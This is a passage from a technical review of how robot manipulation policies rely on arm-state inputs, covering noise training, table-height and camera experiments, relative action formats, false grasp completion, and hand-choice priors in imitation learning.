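The measured biases ranged from −0.003 to −0.052 across both tasks and both learners, which rules out the rival explanation, since it predicted −0.37 to −0.75. The size of the bias does not fit the anchor account in every case. The formula Malili first registered used the wrong variance, which left the official verdict for the MLP on Can undecided. Malili registered a corrected formula before the diffusion data on Can, and those data agreed with it. But for diffusion on Square, the measured bias of −0.008 is closer to zero than the −0.031 the corrected formula gives.

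A policy that follows only 23% of a change in the reading and still aims correctly must get the rest of the position from its other inputs, which are the gripper's pose and opening and the object's orientation. Malili added no noise to these. The nut's orientation is unique to each demonstration, so a policy could in principle use it to look up a memorised position. A preregistered test found no sign of this, and the discount was the same whether or not the nut's placement was in the training data. Two toy tasks also suggest that memorisation is not the explanation. The standard method worked well in them, and their only exact input was task progress, which reveals nothing about the individual object.

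The accuracy of the guess is still puzzling, because no separate model has recovered the nut's position from the exact inputs to within 6.5 mm. A neural network trained to do this explained 54% of the variance 1.5 seconds into the task, which leaves an error of about 23 mm. Malili treats such results as a lower limit on what the inputs reveal.

Policies rely on the arm's pose partly because they fit their guess of the object's position to the training data. On Square with 12 mm of noise, the MLP's $\alpha$ was 0.60 with 200 demonstrations, 0.50 with 100 and 0.36 with 50. With fewer demonstrations, the network can use arm poses to fit the recorded object positions more closely than it can predict new ones, so it gives the reading less weight. With 200 demonstrations, the error of the guess at new placements was 1.1 to 1.4 times what the policy's weighting implied. With 50, it was 1.7 to 3.5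 times. Policies trained on only a few dozen demonstrations are therefore likely to rely more on the arm's pose, even though the guess is less accurate.

The formula doesn't fit the result along the other horizontal axis of Square. The nut's position varied by only 1.4 mm there, so a policy would lose almost nothing by ignoring a reading with 12 mm of noise, and its $\alpha$ should be at most 0.05. The diffusion policies had an $\alpha$ of 0.37, about the same as on the axis where the nut did move. The formula describes axes along which objects vary, and even there "optimal weighting" overstates what the networks learn.

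### When the policy moves the arm

In a demonstration, the arm's pose is evidence of the object's position because a person who could see the object moved the arm into that pose. When the policy runs by itself, the pose results from the policy's earlier estimates of the object's position. If those estimates were wrong, a new estimate based on the pose will be wrong in the same direction.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows the same mistake in a game with two boxes, one of which hides a prize. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's behaviour correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing the location, it picks a box at random and, by the same rule, predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the chance is still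 one half. In theory, the remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which carry no information about the prize's location, and to learn only from their consequences.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy and Choudhury, 2022) proves a related result for imitation. Learners trained only on an expert's recordings treat their own poor actions as if the expert had taken them, which often leads them to repeat past actions. Learners that practise in the environment during training can learn to recover. Malili's policies are misled by the arm's pose rather than by a record of past actions, but the pose is largely the sum of those actions.

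If a reading is always 10 mm too far to the left, for example because the camera is badly calibrated, a policy with $\alpha = 0.23$ shifts its estimate by 2.3 mm in the open-loop measurement. In closed loop, it also moves the arm accordingly. If we assume for simplicity that the new guess equals the last estimate, the next estimate is off by $2.3 + 0.23 \times 7.7 = 4.1$ mm. The error is 7.3 mm after five rounds and 9.3 mm after ten, so the low weight on the reading only delays the error.

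Malili's argument does not rely on this simplification. Until the gripper touches something, a policy whose readings have a constant 10 mm offset receives exactly the same inputs as it would if the readings were correct and the object were 10 mm to the left, so it must behave the same way in both cases. A competent policy follows the object when it moves, so it will also follow the offset, whatever its $\alpha$.

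To test this, Malili ran 24 noise-trained policies with constant offsets of 10 mm and recorded where the gripper was when it first started to close. The closed-loop sensitivity $\rho$ is the resulting shift in aim per millimetre of offset, relative to the policy trained on exact readings. It was higher than $\alpha$ in all 24. Nine policies did not qualify for the preregistered test, either because they did the task too poorly or because their $\alpha$ was so close to 1 that "protected" and "unprotected" were nearly indistinguishable.

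None of the other 15 kept its open-loop protection, although for one, a diffusion policy on Square, the margin of error reaches down to $\alpha$. The registered prediction was stricter. It said that every policy would follow the offset fully, with $\rho$ at least 0.80 and more than halfway from $\alpha$ to 1. Only 8 of the 15 did, five MLPs and three diffusion policies. The other 7 fell in between, and Malili recorded the verdict as mixed.

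The MLPs' partial resistance to the false offset was a defect, because it came from responding too weakly to any change in the object's position. When Malili moved the real object by 10 mm and gave exact readings, the MLPs' aim shifted almost exactly as much as it had with the false offset (a correlation of 0.94). The three in-between MLPs followed the real object only 60% to 81% of the way. Nobody has run this check on the four in-between diffusion policies, so their resistance may still offer some real protection.

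### The cost in completed tasks

Diffusion policies that relied less on the reading also succeeded less often, even when the readings at test time were perfect. On Can, success was 100% for policies trained on exact readings, 88% for those trained with 6 mm of noise, 65% with 12 mm and 22% with 24 mm. On Square, it fell from 82% to 43%. Reliance and success were only weakly related for the MLPs.

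Malili then used $\alpha$ to predict the success of new policies on Can before running them. A curve fitted to the earlier policies used the measured $\alpha$ of policies trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise to predict 76.0% and 40.2% success. The results over 120 attempts each were 75.8% and 37.5%. This makes $\alpha$ useful for judging a policy before running it, but it doesn't show that a low $\alpha$ causes failure. A curve based on the amount of training noise predicted the outcomes just as well, and noisy training may harm policies in other ways.

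The diffusion policies also did not become more robust to the kind of noise they had trained on. With 12 mm of noise drawn anew for each reading, no noise-trained group did better on average than the policies trained on exact readings, and some did far worse on the Can task. Noise that changes this quickly partly cancels out over successive action chunks anyway. Noise training did improve MLPs by 17 to 30 points on the Square task, so the result depends on the learner. The result also covers only noise on the object's position. In *MAVP* (2026), adding noise to the robot's own pose raised a mobile robot's success under independent pose errors.

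### From coordinates to cameras

All of Malili's robot experiments ran in simulation, with object coordinates as input and artificial Gaussian noise. The closed-loop success rates come from 30 to 60 attempts per policy. The formula has not been tested on policies that take images as input. A visuomotor policy has no separate position reading with a known $s$, and its errors depend on the viewpoint and on what hides the object. These errors can last for a whole attempt, like the constant offset that the arm's pose did not reliably protect against.

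Measurements inside MolmoBot, an image-based VLA, suggest that the conditions for the effect exist there too. Its action expert receives the state directly but gets the target's position only through the vision-language part of the model. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that linear readouts of the action expert's activations recovered the gripper's position almost exactly and the target's position with larger errors. Guessing the target's position from the arm's pose would improve predictions when the pose is the more precise of the two. The study did not measure how much MolmoBot's estimate of the target depends on the pose.

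## Policies tied to absolute arm positions, and policies trained without the state

Zhao, Lu and colleagues recorded all their pen demonstrations at a table 80 cm high. They fine-tuned the π0 model on these recordings with relative end-effector actions, then tested it with the table at 72, 80 and 90 cm. The robot succeeded in every trial at 80 cm and in none at the other two heights.

### The table-height test

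To find the cause, they changed the arm-position information given to the policy and, in one version, the wrist cameras. They ran 30 trials of each version at each height and counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task.

| State given to the policy | Wrist cameras | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | One normal | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Readings corrected for the table's height | One normal | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
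| Random noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading | One normal | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| None | One normal | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| None | Two wide-angle | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

Moving the table changes both the overhead camera's picture and the height reading, so either could have caused the failure with true readings. Zhao, Lu and colleagues corrected the height reading by the distance the table had moved, so at 90 cm the policy received values 10 cm below the true ones. With this correction, the robot succeeded in all 60 trials even though the pictures still showed the table at its new height, so the height reading had caused the failure.

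A policy that had stored the pen's height as a constant would fail in this way. With the table at 90 cm, it would steer the gripper towards a point 10 cm below the pen, and with the table at 72 cm, it would close the gripper 8 cm above it. Correcting the readings does not fix this, because someone has to measure the table first and the policy still moves to a memorised height. A taller pen holder on the same table could still make it fail.

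By the same logic as in Malili's experiments, adding noise to the height reading should make the policy rely less on that reading. The noise helped only partly. It shifted the reading by at most 5 cm in training, whereas the new table heights shifted it by 8 and 10 cm, and success was lower for the larger shift. The policy still succeeded every time at 80 cm, so the task does not require the exact height. Zhao, Lu and colleagues take this as a hint that the state may be unnecessary altogether, but they added no noise to the other readings.

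Removing the state worked better than adding noise to it, but the robot still failed 13 times out of 30 at 90 cm with the normal wrist camera. With the same camera and readings corrected to measure height from the tabletop, it never failed. Height was evidently useful to the policy, and the harm came from measuring it from a fixed point instead of from the table.

### Why the actions must be relative to the gripper

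Zhao, Lu and colleagues set two conditions for removing the state. The policy must output relative end-effector actions, and the cameras must show everything the task requires, which the researchers call full task observation.

Raising the table leaves the correct gripper displacement unchanged, provided the gripper is at the same height above the table. If the gripper's height went from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta x_t$ in a demonstration, then on a table raised by $d$ the same output moves it to

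$$(x_t + d) + \Delta x_t = x_{t+1} + d$$

which is the right place on the raised table. A policy that outputs absolute targets would command $x_{t+1}$ and miss by $d$.

Joint changes fail less obviously, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's current angles. Suppose the gripper is 60 cm in front of the shoulder joint and level with it. Turning the shoulder down by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, lowers the gripper by 6 cm. If the gripper starts 10 cm above the shoulder, the same turn lowers it by 6 cm and also moves it 1 cm forward.

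In the experiments, state-free policies with all four action types succeeded every time at the original table height and holder position. With relative end-effector actions, the success rate was 98% at new table heights and 58% with the holder moved. With absolute end-effector, absolute joint or relative joint actions, the success rate was zero in both tests. For relative joint actions, this is lower than expected from the geometry, since cameras could help to correct an error of a centimetre. Zhao, Lu and colleagues compared the action types only without the state. A policy that outputs joint changes might do better with the state, because it would then have the current joint angles.

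They took the relative format from *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which describes a hand-held gripper for recording demonstrations without a robot. In that system, every pose in an action chunk is relative to the gripper's pose at the start of the chunk, and moving the robot's base during a task does not affect performance. The system also keeps the state as an input but expresses past gripper poses relative to the current one, so a policy can have information about its own movement without an absolute position. *RealDexUMI* (2026), which describes a wearable device for recording hand demonstrations, leaves the absolute hand pose out of the observation because the coordinate frame of the recording may have no known relation to the base of the robot that later does the task.

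A relative action can also be measured from the previous step instead of from the start of the chunk, but then errors add up. If every step in a 30-step chunk is 1 mm too far to the left, the last target is 30 mm off, compared with 1 mm when each target is measured from the start. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the chunk's length when actions are measured from the previous step. On real robots, policies with actions measured from the start of the chunk did about 10% better on average.

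The study by Feng and colleagues, with more than 13,000 real trials, also suggests that some of the benefit of relative actions is unrelated to moved objects. Objects in the real-robot tests started in the same grid of positions as in the demonstrations, yet relative end-effector actions beat absolute ones by 15 points for an ACT-style policy and 11 for a flow-matching one, averaged over all platforms. Relative joint actions did slightly better than relative end-effector actions in these tests, but end-effector actions did better when the policy was trained on two kinds of robot or adapted from a pretrained model. End-effector actions are therefore the natural choice for a policy without the state, but not the best format for every purpose.

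The direction of a displacement also depends on the coordinate frame. "Five centimetres forward" can mean forward for the robot or for the gripper. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports better generalization with the gripper's frame, which moves with the wrist camera. The choice should matter most when an object or the robot has turned. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested shifts in position but not rotations.

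### What the cameras have to show

A policy that receives the arm's state can move to the memorised position of a pen holder that no camera shows, but a state-free policy has to find the holder in the images.

The normal wrist camera has a field of view of 87° by 58°. Pointing straight down from 20 cm up, it covers about 38 by 22 cm, while a 120° by 120° wide-angle camera covers about 69 by 69 cm. Zhao, Lu and colleagues mounted two wide-angle cameras on the gripper, one above and one below, so that the gripper would not hide the space beneath it. They then tested state-free policies with different parts of this camera system, making the weaker versions by cropping images or masking whole cameras. In the table, the holder test results are averages over shifts of 5 and 10 cm.

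| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | New table heights | Holder moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 22% | 13% |
| One normal | Yes | 87% | 27% |
| Two normal | Yes | 92% | 40% |
| One wide-angle | Yes | 92% | 50% |
| Two wide-angle | Yes | 98% | 58% |
| Two wide-angle | No | 100% | 100% |

The 87% for one normal camera differs from the result in the table-height test, where the same set-up succeeded in 47 of 60 trials (78%). If these were two separate runs, differences of less than 10 points between rows mean little. The gains with the holder moved are large enough to matter either way.

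Removing the overhead camera helped most, and its effect was clearer in harder tests. With the table at 100 cm, success was zero with the overhead camera and 100% without it. When the experimenters moved the holder by 20 cm, success was zero with the camera and 80% without it. With a holder raised to twice its height, success was 47% with the camera and 87% without it. This last test is the best evidence that the policy located the holder, because it changed the holder's height above the table, so a memorised movement relative to the tabletop would have been wrong.

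Zhao, Lu and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed overhead camera shows a scene unlike any in training, whereas a wrist camera moves with the gripper and can return to a familiar view. A second reason may be that the overhead camera also shows where the gripper is above the table. In the demonstrations the holder never moved, so the gripper's position in the image predicted the remaining displacement $h - x$ just as the state did. A policy trained without the joint readings could then still learn the shortcut from the images. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) supports the premise, reporting that in the fixed scenes of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the arm's state can largely be estimated from the images.

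Some tasks require a fixed camera as well as a wrist camera. In *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that a fixed camera could harm generalization when the wrist camera showed enough. But in simulated tasks where the target started out of the wrist camera's view, policies needed the fixed camera to learn reliably. The best approach used both cameras but limited how much information the network could take from the fixed one. It averaged 84% success on new object positions, against 67% for using both without that limit.

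### Other tasks, networks and robots

Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested two more pick-and-place tasks (lifting a bottle off a step and putting a lid on a teacup), folding a shirt with two arms, and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator with a whole-body robot. Removing the state raised average success across the tasks from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% with horizontal shifts.

The shirt and refrigerator tasks had 10,000 training demonstrations instead of 300, and both versions of the policy used the normal wrist camera. For the shirt, the experimenters moved one arm by 15 cm, or both arms in opposite directions. The policy succeeded 18% of the time with the state and 83% without it. When they moved the refrigerator by 5 or 10 cm, it succeeded 12% of the time with the state and 78% without it. A large dataset evidently does not prevent the problem if every demonstration has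 the same layout.

Removing the state also helped policies other than π0. With wide-angle cameras, it raised ACT's success rate from 0% to 93% at new heights and from 8% to 52% when the holder was moved. Diffusion Policy's success rate rose from 0% to 87% and from 0% to 53%, respectively. The code change is small. In π0, as the project page shows, it leaves the projected state out of the inputs to the part of the network that produces actions.

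State-free policies also needed fewer demonstrations. Zhao, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with and without the state on 300, 200, 100 and 50 demonstrations of the pen task, then tested the policies without changing the layout. With fewer demonstrations, the success rate fell much faster for the policies with the state. This fits Malili's finding that a network trained on fewer demonstrations relied more on the arm's pose.

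Shirt-folding policies trained on one pair of arms were fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations from a human-like robot. After 5,000 training steps, the success rate was 33% with the state and 70% without it. After 10,000 steps, the rates were 77% and 97%. The two robots measured gripper positions from different origins, one on the table and the other on the robot, so the policy with the state had to relearn what its readings meant. Converting the readings to a common origin might have removed part of this gap.

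When nothing was moved, removing the state barely changed success rates. Both versions of the policy succeeded every time on the three pick-and-place tasks, and their success rates were within about three points of each other on the shirt and refrigerator tasks. On LIBERO, π0 averaged 93.8% with the state and 94.5% without it. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a large VLA that omits the state by default, after tests in another simulator showed that including it added at most 1.3 points. But this does not hold for every policy. In *Let It Be Simple*, a policy without the state succeeded only 2% to 44% of the time on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

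Zhao, Lu and colleagues name two weaknesses of state-free policies. Moving the robot and table to a place with a different background may require more fine-tuning. On two-armed robots, an arm the task does not use sometimes moves unexpectedly because its camera shows something unfamiliar.

### Remedies that kept the state

They also tried to fix the pen policy without removing the state input, using two wide-angle cameras and the same tests at 72 and 90 cm.

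| Remedy | Success at new heights |
|---|---|
| Noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading | 63% |
| Demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm | 12% |
| Training on the pen and bottle tasks together | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged | 0% |
| No state | 98% |

The policy trained at varied table heights did poorly, but the test heights were 3 cm below and 6 cm above the training range, so the result shows only that the policy could not extrapolate. The training data had 30 demonstrations at each of ten heights, about as many in total as before. This variety should break the link between the arm's absolute height and the pen's, so the policy may have worked well at heights within the range.

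Noise covered almost the same range of height readings as real variation but helped far more. A plausible reason is that real variation leaves the reading accurate, so the policy can keep using it alongside the camera images and then encounter readings outside the training range in the test. Noise makes the reading less reliable, which may lead the policy to rely more on the images during training.

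Zhao, Lu and colleagues conclude from these failures that state input inherently limits spatial generalization. The corrected readings in their table-height test are evidence against a claim that strong, and so is an earlier experiment by Hsu and colleagues. Hsu's group trained a real arm to grasp a sponge from 360 demonstrations, and the policy always received the gripper's position relative to the robot's base. With a wrist camera and no fixed camera, the arm succeeded 85% of the time at the original height, 50% with the surface 5 cm lower and 65% with it 5 cm higher. With only a fixed camera, the corresponding rates were 85%, 10% and 0%. So a policy with absolute state can work at a new height, at least when the change is smaller than in the table-height test and the gripper starts from varied positions, as it did in Hsu's data.

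### How much comes from deleting the state

On the pen task, using two wide-angle cameras while keeping the state as an input still gave zero success at new heights and with the holder moved. Relative actions alone were not enough either, since the policy that failed the table-height test already used them.

Removing the state produced most of the improvement at new heights. With the normal camera, it raised success from zero to 78% or 87%, depending on which of two conflicting figures is right, and the wide-angle cameras added the rest. The cameras mattered more for horizontal shifts, where the state-free policy reached only 27% with the normal camera, 58% with the wide-angle pair, and 100% after the overhead camera was also removed. The gain can't be divided into fixed shares for each change, because the wide-angle cameras helped only after the state was removed, and the state-free policy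 worked only with relative end-effector actions.

The shirt and refrigerator tasks best isolate the effect of the state, because both versions used the same camera. Success still rose by more than 65 points. None of the tests included a policy with the state, wide-angle wrist cameras and no overhead camera, though the sponge experiment by Hsu and colleagues suggests that such a policy might not score zero. The way the state enters the network may matter too. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) notes that Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested only designs that feed the state directly to the part that produces actions, and reports better results from feeding it to the vision-language model.

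### Measuring the arm from where it started

If the problem is the reference point for the arm's position, engineers could change that point and still give the policy the position. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tried this on a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on shop shelves. Its shoulder slides along a horizontal and a vertical rail, so the same task can begin at many rail positions. They trained three versions of ACT on 2,500 demonstrations. The first used absolute rail positions, the second subtracted the position at the start of the attempt, $s'_t = s_t - s_0$, and the third received no rail positions and output rail movements relative to the start of each chunk.

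| Rail positions | Success at familiar positions | Success at new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Relative to the start of the attempt | 50% | 25% |
| Not given | 20% | 20% |

Alvarez and colleagues stopped the trials with absolute positions because the robot moved so dangerously, so the zero for that condition partly reflects a safety decision. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the state, because the action format also changed. It is also only a partial test of state-free policies, since every version still received the arm's seven joint angles, the gripper opening and force sensor readings. They added no cameras because they judged that the existing ones showed everything the task required.

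Subtracting the starting position automates the correction that Zhao, Lu and colleagues made to the height reading by hand, but it works only if the robot starts in about the same place relative to its target each time. On a scale from 0 to 4 for partial success, the version with relative positions fell from 3.30 at familiar positions to 2.94 at new ones. The version without rail positions rose from 2.25 to 2.56, but still scored lower than the version with relative positions.

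## Gripper status and starting pose as triggers for the next action

In the pen and table-height experiments, the state affected where the arm moved, but it can also affect which step of the task the robot performs next. In successful demonstrations, a gripper that has closed on the object always holds it, so a policy can learn to start carrying whenever the gripper is closed. If operators start from one arm pose when the object is on the left and from another when it is on the right, the policy can choose a hand without locating the object.

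### Carrying on with an empty gripper

*ReViP* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defines false completion with two binary values. The value $d_t$ is 1 if the policy declares the task complete at time $t$, and $G(I_t)$ is 1 if the camera images $I_t$ show that the robot has reached the goal.

$$\text{false completion} = [\,d_t = 1 \;\land\; G(I_t) = 0\,]$$

The policies they test output only actions, so an observer has to infer $d_t$ from behaviour, such as stopping early or moving an empty gripper to the goal. Li and colleagues use the term for both, although in the second case the robot has wrongly treated only the grasp as complete, not the whole task. Policies can also stop early because they rely on elapsed time, which is a separate problem.

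False completions are easier to count when a system announces that it has finished. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), vision-language models control a robot and announce when they are done. On LIBERO-Pro, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks, no episode ended with a claim of success that the benchmark's own check rejected.

Li and colleagues created a conflict between the gripper reading and the images by making a real robot's gripper close before it had hold of the object. The state then indicated a grasp, while the images showed that there was none. The policy moved on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials when it had the state as an input, compared with 17 of 50 when the state was masked. But masking also lowered success in normal trials from 70% to 40%.

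The drop from 46 to 17 is too large to be chance, but part of it may have occurred because masking made the policy worse overall. Masking reduced normal success to four-sevenths of its former level. If it also cut the chance of reaching the goal in the same proportion, the masked policy would have moved on in about 26 trials without being any better at noticing the empty gripper. In the 17 trials where the masked policy still moved on, it had no gripper reading and may have been responding to closed fingers in the wrist camera image.

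The same error occurs without any interference. For *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by six policies on LIBERO tasks. In one failure, the gripper missed a black bowl and still followed the usual path to the plate. They then restarted policies from 2,178 failure scenes, half the time with the gripper open and half with it fully closed. In the easiest scenes, where retrying the same action would have been enough, π0 succeeded only 39% to 56% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. These scenes include several kinds of error, so the figures do not show how often the gripper reading caused the failure.

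### Changing only the grasp reading

The state of Li and colleagues' robot consists of six joint positions and the gripper opening, so masking all seven numbers cannot show that the gripper reading was the one that mattered. In *VREgo*, Yu (2026) ran a more specific test on a different policy. Yu recorded a person's hand movements with a virtual-reality headset and trained the policy to reproduce them on a simulated arm. The policy receives an image, the objects' positions, the hand's pose and a grasp reading that is either open or closed. Its task is to put a block on a tray and then a cube on the block.

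The policy put the block on the tray in 94 of 100 layouts but completed both steps in only two. In 49 layouts, it never opened the gripper again after setting the block down. For one episode, Yu repeated each of the policy's 155 calls with altered inputs. Flipping the grasp reading flipped the next predicted grasp in 146 calls, while blanking the image made no difference.

In this failure, the reverse of false completion, the robot keeps holding an object it has already delivered. The cause is a pause in the demonstrations. The person's hand typically stayed closed and still for about a second after putting an object down, so the correct next grasp state is "closed" for most of the pause. The policy predicted a release in 144 of the 155 calls, but always at step 48 of a 50-step chunk. The robot executed only eight steps before the next call, and nothing changed during those steps, so the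 new chunk again placed the release at step 48.

Yu then retrained the policy on recordings edited to remove most of the frames without movement. The edits also improved the hand's path around the objects. After retraining, the gripper stayed shut in an average of 5.5 out of 100 layouts, and in none when the robot also executed each chunk up to the planned release. The policy received the grasp reading as an input throughout, so removing it was not necessary to stop the policy from getting stuck.

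### Whether masking is a fair test of removal

Li and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the policy for the masked trials. If they did not, masking gave a false arm posture to a policy trained with the state, which may explain some of the fall from 70% to 40%.

The effect of masking the state also depends on where the state enters the network. π0 computes its image and language features without the state, so masking affects only the part that produces actions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared the same inputs with the state switched on and off, and found that in designs that feed the state to the vision-language model, switching it off also changed how the model represented the images.

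The effect of removing the robot's state from a policy's input varies widely on LIBERO. Li and colleagues found that masking it lowered π0's average success only from 94.2% to 90.5%, and Zhao, Lu and colleagues found no loss when they trained π0 without it. But in *Let It Be Simple*, a smaller policy without the state failed most of the time. It predicted the recorded movements about as accurately as the full policy, which suggests that the researchers had retrained it and not just masked its input, but it had trouble with the grasp. The researchers restarted 18 of its failed attempts from shortly before the grasp, twice each. The full policy succeeded in 94% of these restarts and the policy without the state in 6%. Even from positions that the full policy had reached in successful attempts, the policy without the state succeeded only 39% of the time. For this small network, the state was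 most useful at the grasp, which is also when a misleading gripper reading can do harm.

### What the readings reveal about a failed attempt

The gripper reading can also help a robot detect a missed grasp, since the fingers then close completely. The early-closure test may have produced such a reading. But a policy trained only on successful grasps has no examples from which to learn the difference between a gripper closed on an object and one closed on nothing.

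*ACiT* (2026) describes a policy that relies mainly on the robot's own readings and uses vision to adjust the prediction for each joint. In one real-robot run, it missed a cube, backed off and picked the cube up on a later attempt. Competing policies kept searching in place after a miss in the runs the researchers inspected. The researchers think vision is misleading here because the cube has only shifted within the workspace, while the gripper reading shows that the grasp failed. The demonstrations included examples of backing off and retrying, which may have mattered as much as the greater reliance on the robot's own readings.

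A robot can also use fixed thresholds to recognise an empty grasp. *AGM* (2026) describes a memory system for a frozen VLA. On its normalized scale of gripper width, a value below 0.030 counts as closed and a value below 0.008 as empty. The reading must persist for five frames. The system then uses a camera to track a grid of 36 points around the gripper as it rises 3 cm, and accepts the grasp only if the measured motion reaches four pixels.

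Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how much arm joint movement reveals about failure without data on the gripper's opening or camera images. The study used two simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed, then kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check of the robot's readings had counted as successes. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 insertions had actually failed.

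A classifier given only joint-velocity statistics detected 97% of failed transfers but 65% of failed insertions. A classifier given the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image detected 99% and 94%, respectively. Bedi calls the joint-data results optimistic upper bounds. The simulated sensors had no noise, and velocity differences between successes and failures could be as small as one part in a thousand. In the insertion task, the scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's movement partly reflected where the peg was.

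### Adding visual progress cues

Li and colleagues' remedy, also called ReViP, keeps the state and adds information about task progress. A separate vision-language model, the observer, receives the instruction and a picture of the whole workspace, then lists what is visible and names the current stage. After a drop, for example, it may report that the cream cheese is not in the gripper and that the next step is to locate it.

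ReViP combines the observer's internal features into a single vector $z_t$. A small network turns $z_t$ into two further vectors, $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$, which rescale and shift the image and language features $P_t$ of the policy:

$$\tilde{P}_t = P_t + \alpha\,(\gamma_t \odot P_t + \beta_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes feature-by-feature multiplication, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that sets the strength of the change. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a feature with the value 2 becomes $2 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1$. At the start of training, $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ are close to zero, so the policy begins almost identical to π0.

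Before training, the observer processes every step of the demonstrations. This gives the policy many examples in which the object is not yet in the gripper and the correct action is to approach it. The observer's output after a drop should resemble its output in those examples, which probably explains why the policy tries to grasp the object again. ReViP adds visual information but leaves the state input unchanged, so an improvement does not prove that the state caused the original failures.

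To test the method, Li and colleagues changed the scene in eight LIBERO tasks while keeping the instruction the same:

- **Object drop (five tasks).** Once the gripper has stayed closed for a fixed time, the simulator forces it open. The robot gets 30 to 50 extra steps to pick the object up again.
- **Distractor swap (two tasks).** The target trades places with a similar object, such as butter with cream cheese.
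- **Relayout (one task).** A bowl and the place where it belongs both move to new positions.

The table compares ReViP with π0, on which it is built, and with π0-FAST, a version that outputs actions as a sequence of tokens.

| Test | π0 | π0-FAST | ReViP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object drop | 38% | 37% | 65% |
| Distractor swap | 15% | 40% | 39% |
| Relayout | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| Average of the eight tasks | 36% | 44% | 62% |

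These success rates are also lowered by failures unrelated to false completion, such as a clumsy second grasp. Distractor swap and relayout mainly test whether the policy can find objects that have moved, and π0-FAST did about as well as ReViP on those tests. ReViP's clearest gain is in the drop test. But forcing the gripper open also changes the gripper reading, at least briefly, so a policy that carries on after a drop is failing to respond to its state as well as to the images.

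ReViP averaged 62% with a 72-billion-parameter observer, 26 points above π0. With a 3-billion-parameter observer, the gain was 23 points. Inference took 62.4 ms, compared with 44.6 ms for π0. ReViP also raised average success on the standard LIBERO tasks from 94.2% to 96.7%. When built on the newer π0.5 model, which succeeded in 54% of drop tests on its own, ReViP reached 68%.

Another option is to train on demonstrations of recovery. Liu and colleagues added 3,184 such demonstrations to GR00T N1.5's training data. Success from their failure scenes rose only from 17.8% to 21.2%, and success on standard LIBERO tasks barely changed.

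On a real robot, ReViP completed 9 of 20 trials in which the object dropped, compared with 3 of 20 for π0. ReViP still seemed to make some false completions in a task that required putting a toy in a drawer and then closing the drawer. In ten trials, π0 put the toy in twice but closed the drawer eight times, while ReViP put the toy in five times and closed the drawer all ten times. If both counts come from the same trials, ReViP closed the drawer without the toy inside in five of them.

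### Choosing a hand from the starting pose

The state can also influence a choice before the robot moves. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) studied policies based on GR00T N1.5 that control a simulated humanoid. The robot has to pick up an apple with either hand and put it on a plate.

An early dataset of 306 demonstrations used one starting pose for apples on the left and another for apples on the right, with both poses used for apples in the centre. The starting pose therefore predicted the correct hand whenever the apple was off-centre, and in preliminary runs the policy tended to rely on the pose instead of responding consistently to the apple.

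Jung and Park replaced these data with 304 demonstrations from eight starting poses, each paired equally often with the apple on the left and on the right. Across six test poses, success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for a policy without wrist cameras and from 14.2% to 72.5% for one with them. The new dataset broke the link between pose and side, but it also contained more poses, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. A dataset with two poses, each paired with both sides, would have separated the two effects.

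### Measuring the preference for a hand

Success rates do not reveal which hand the robot tried to use, so Jung and Park defined a hand-preference score. For each joint, they take the difference between the commanded position and the current one, and divide it by that joint's typical variation. They combine these values into an activity level for each side of the body, averaged over the first 120 timesteps. If $A_R$ and $A_L$ are the levels for the right and left sides, the score is

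$$H = \frac{A_R - A_L}{A_R + A_L}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that only the right side moves, and −1 means that only the left side does. A score near zero can mean that both sides move equally or that neither moves much.

Let $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_r$ be the average scores with the apple on the left and on the right. Jung and Park separate a fixed preference from a response to the apple:

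$$H_{\text{prior}} = \frac{\mu_\ell + \mu_r}{2}, \qquad H_{\text{target}} = \frac{\mu_r - \mu_\ell}{2}$$

A policy that scores −0.5 when the apple is on the left and 0.5 when it is on the right has no fixed preference and a response to the apple of 0.5. If it scores 0.5 in both cases, it has a fixed right-hand preference of 0.5 and no response to the apple.

### Swapping joint values between two poses

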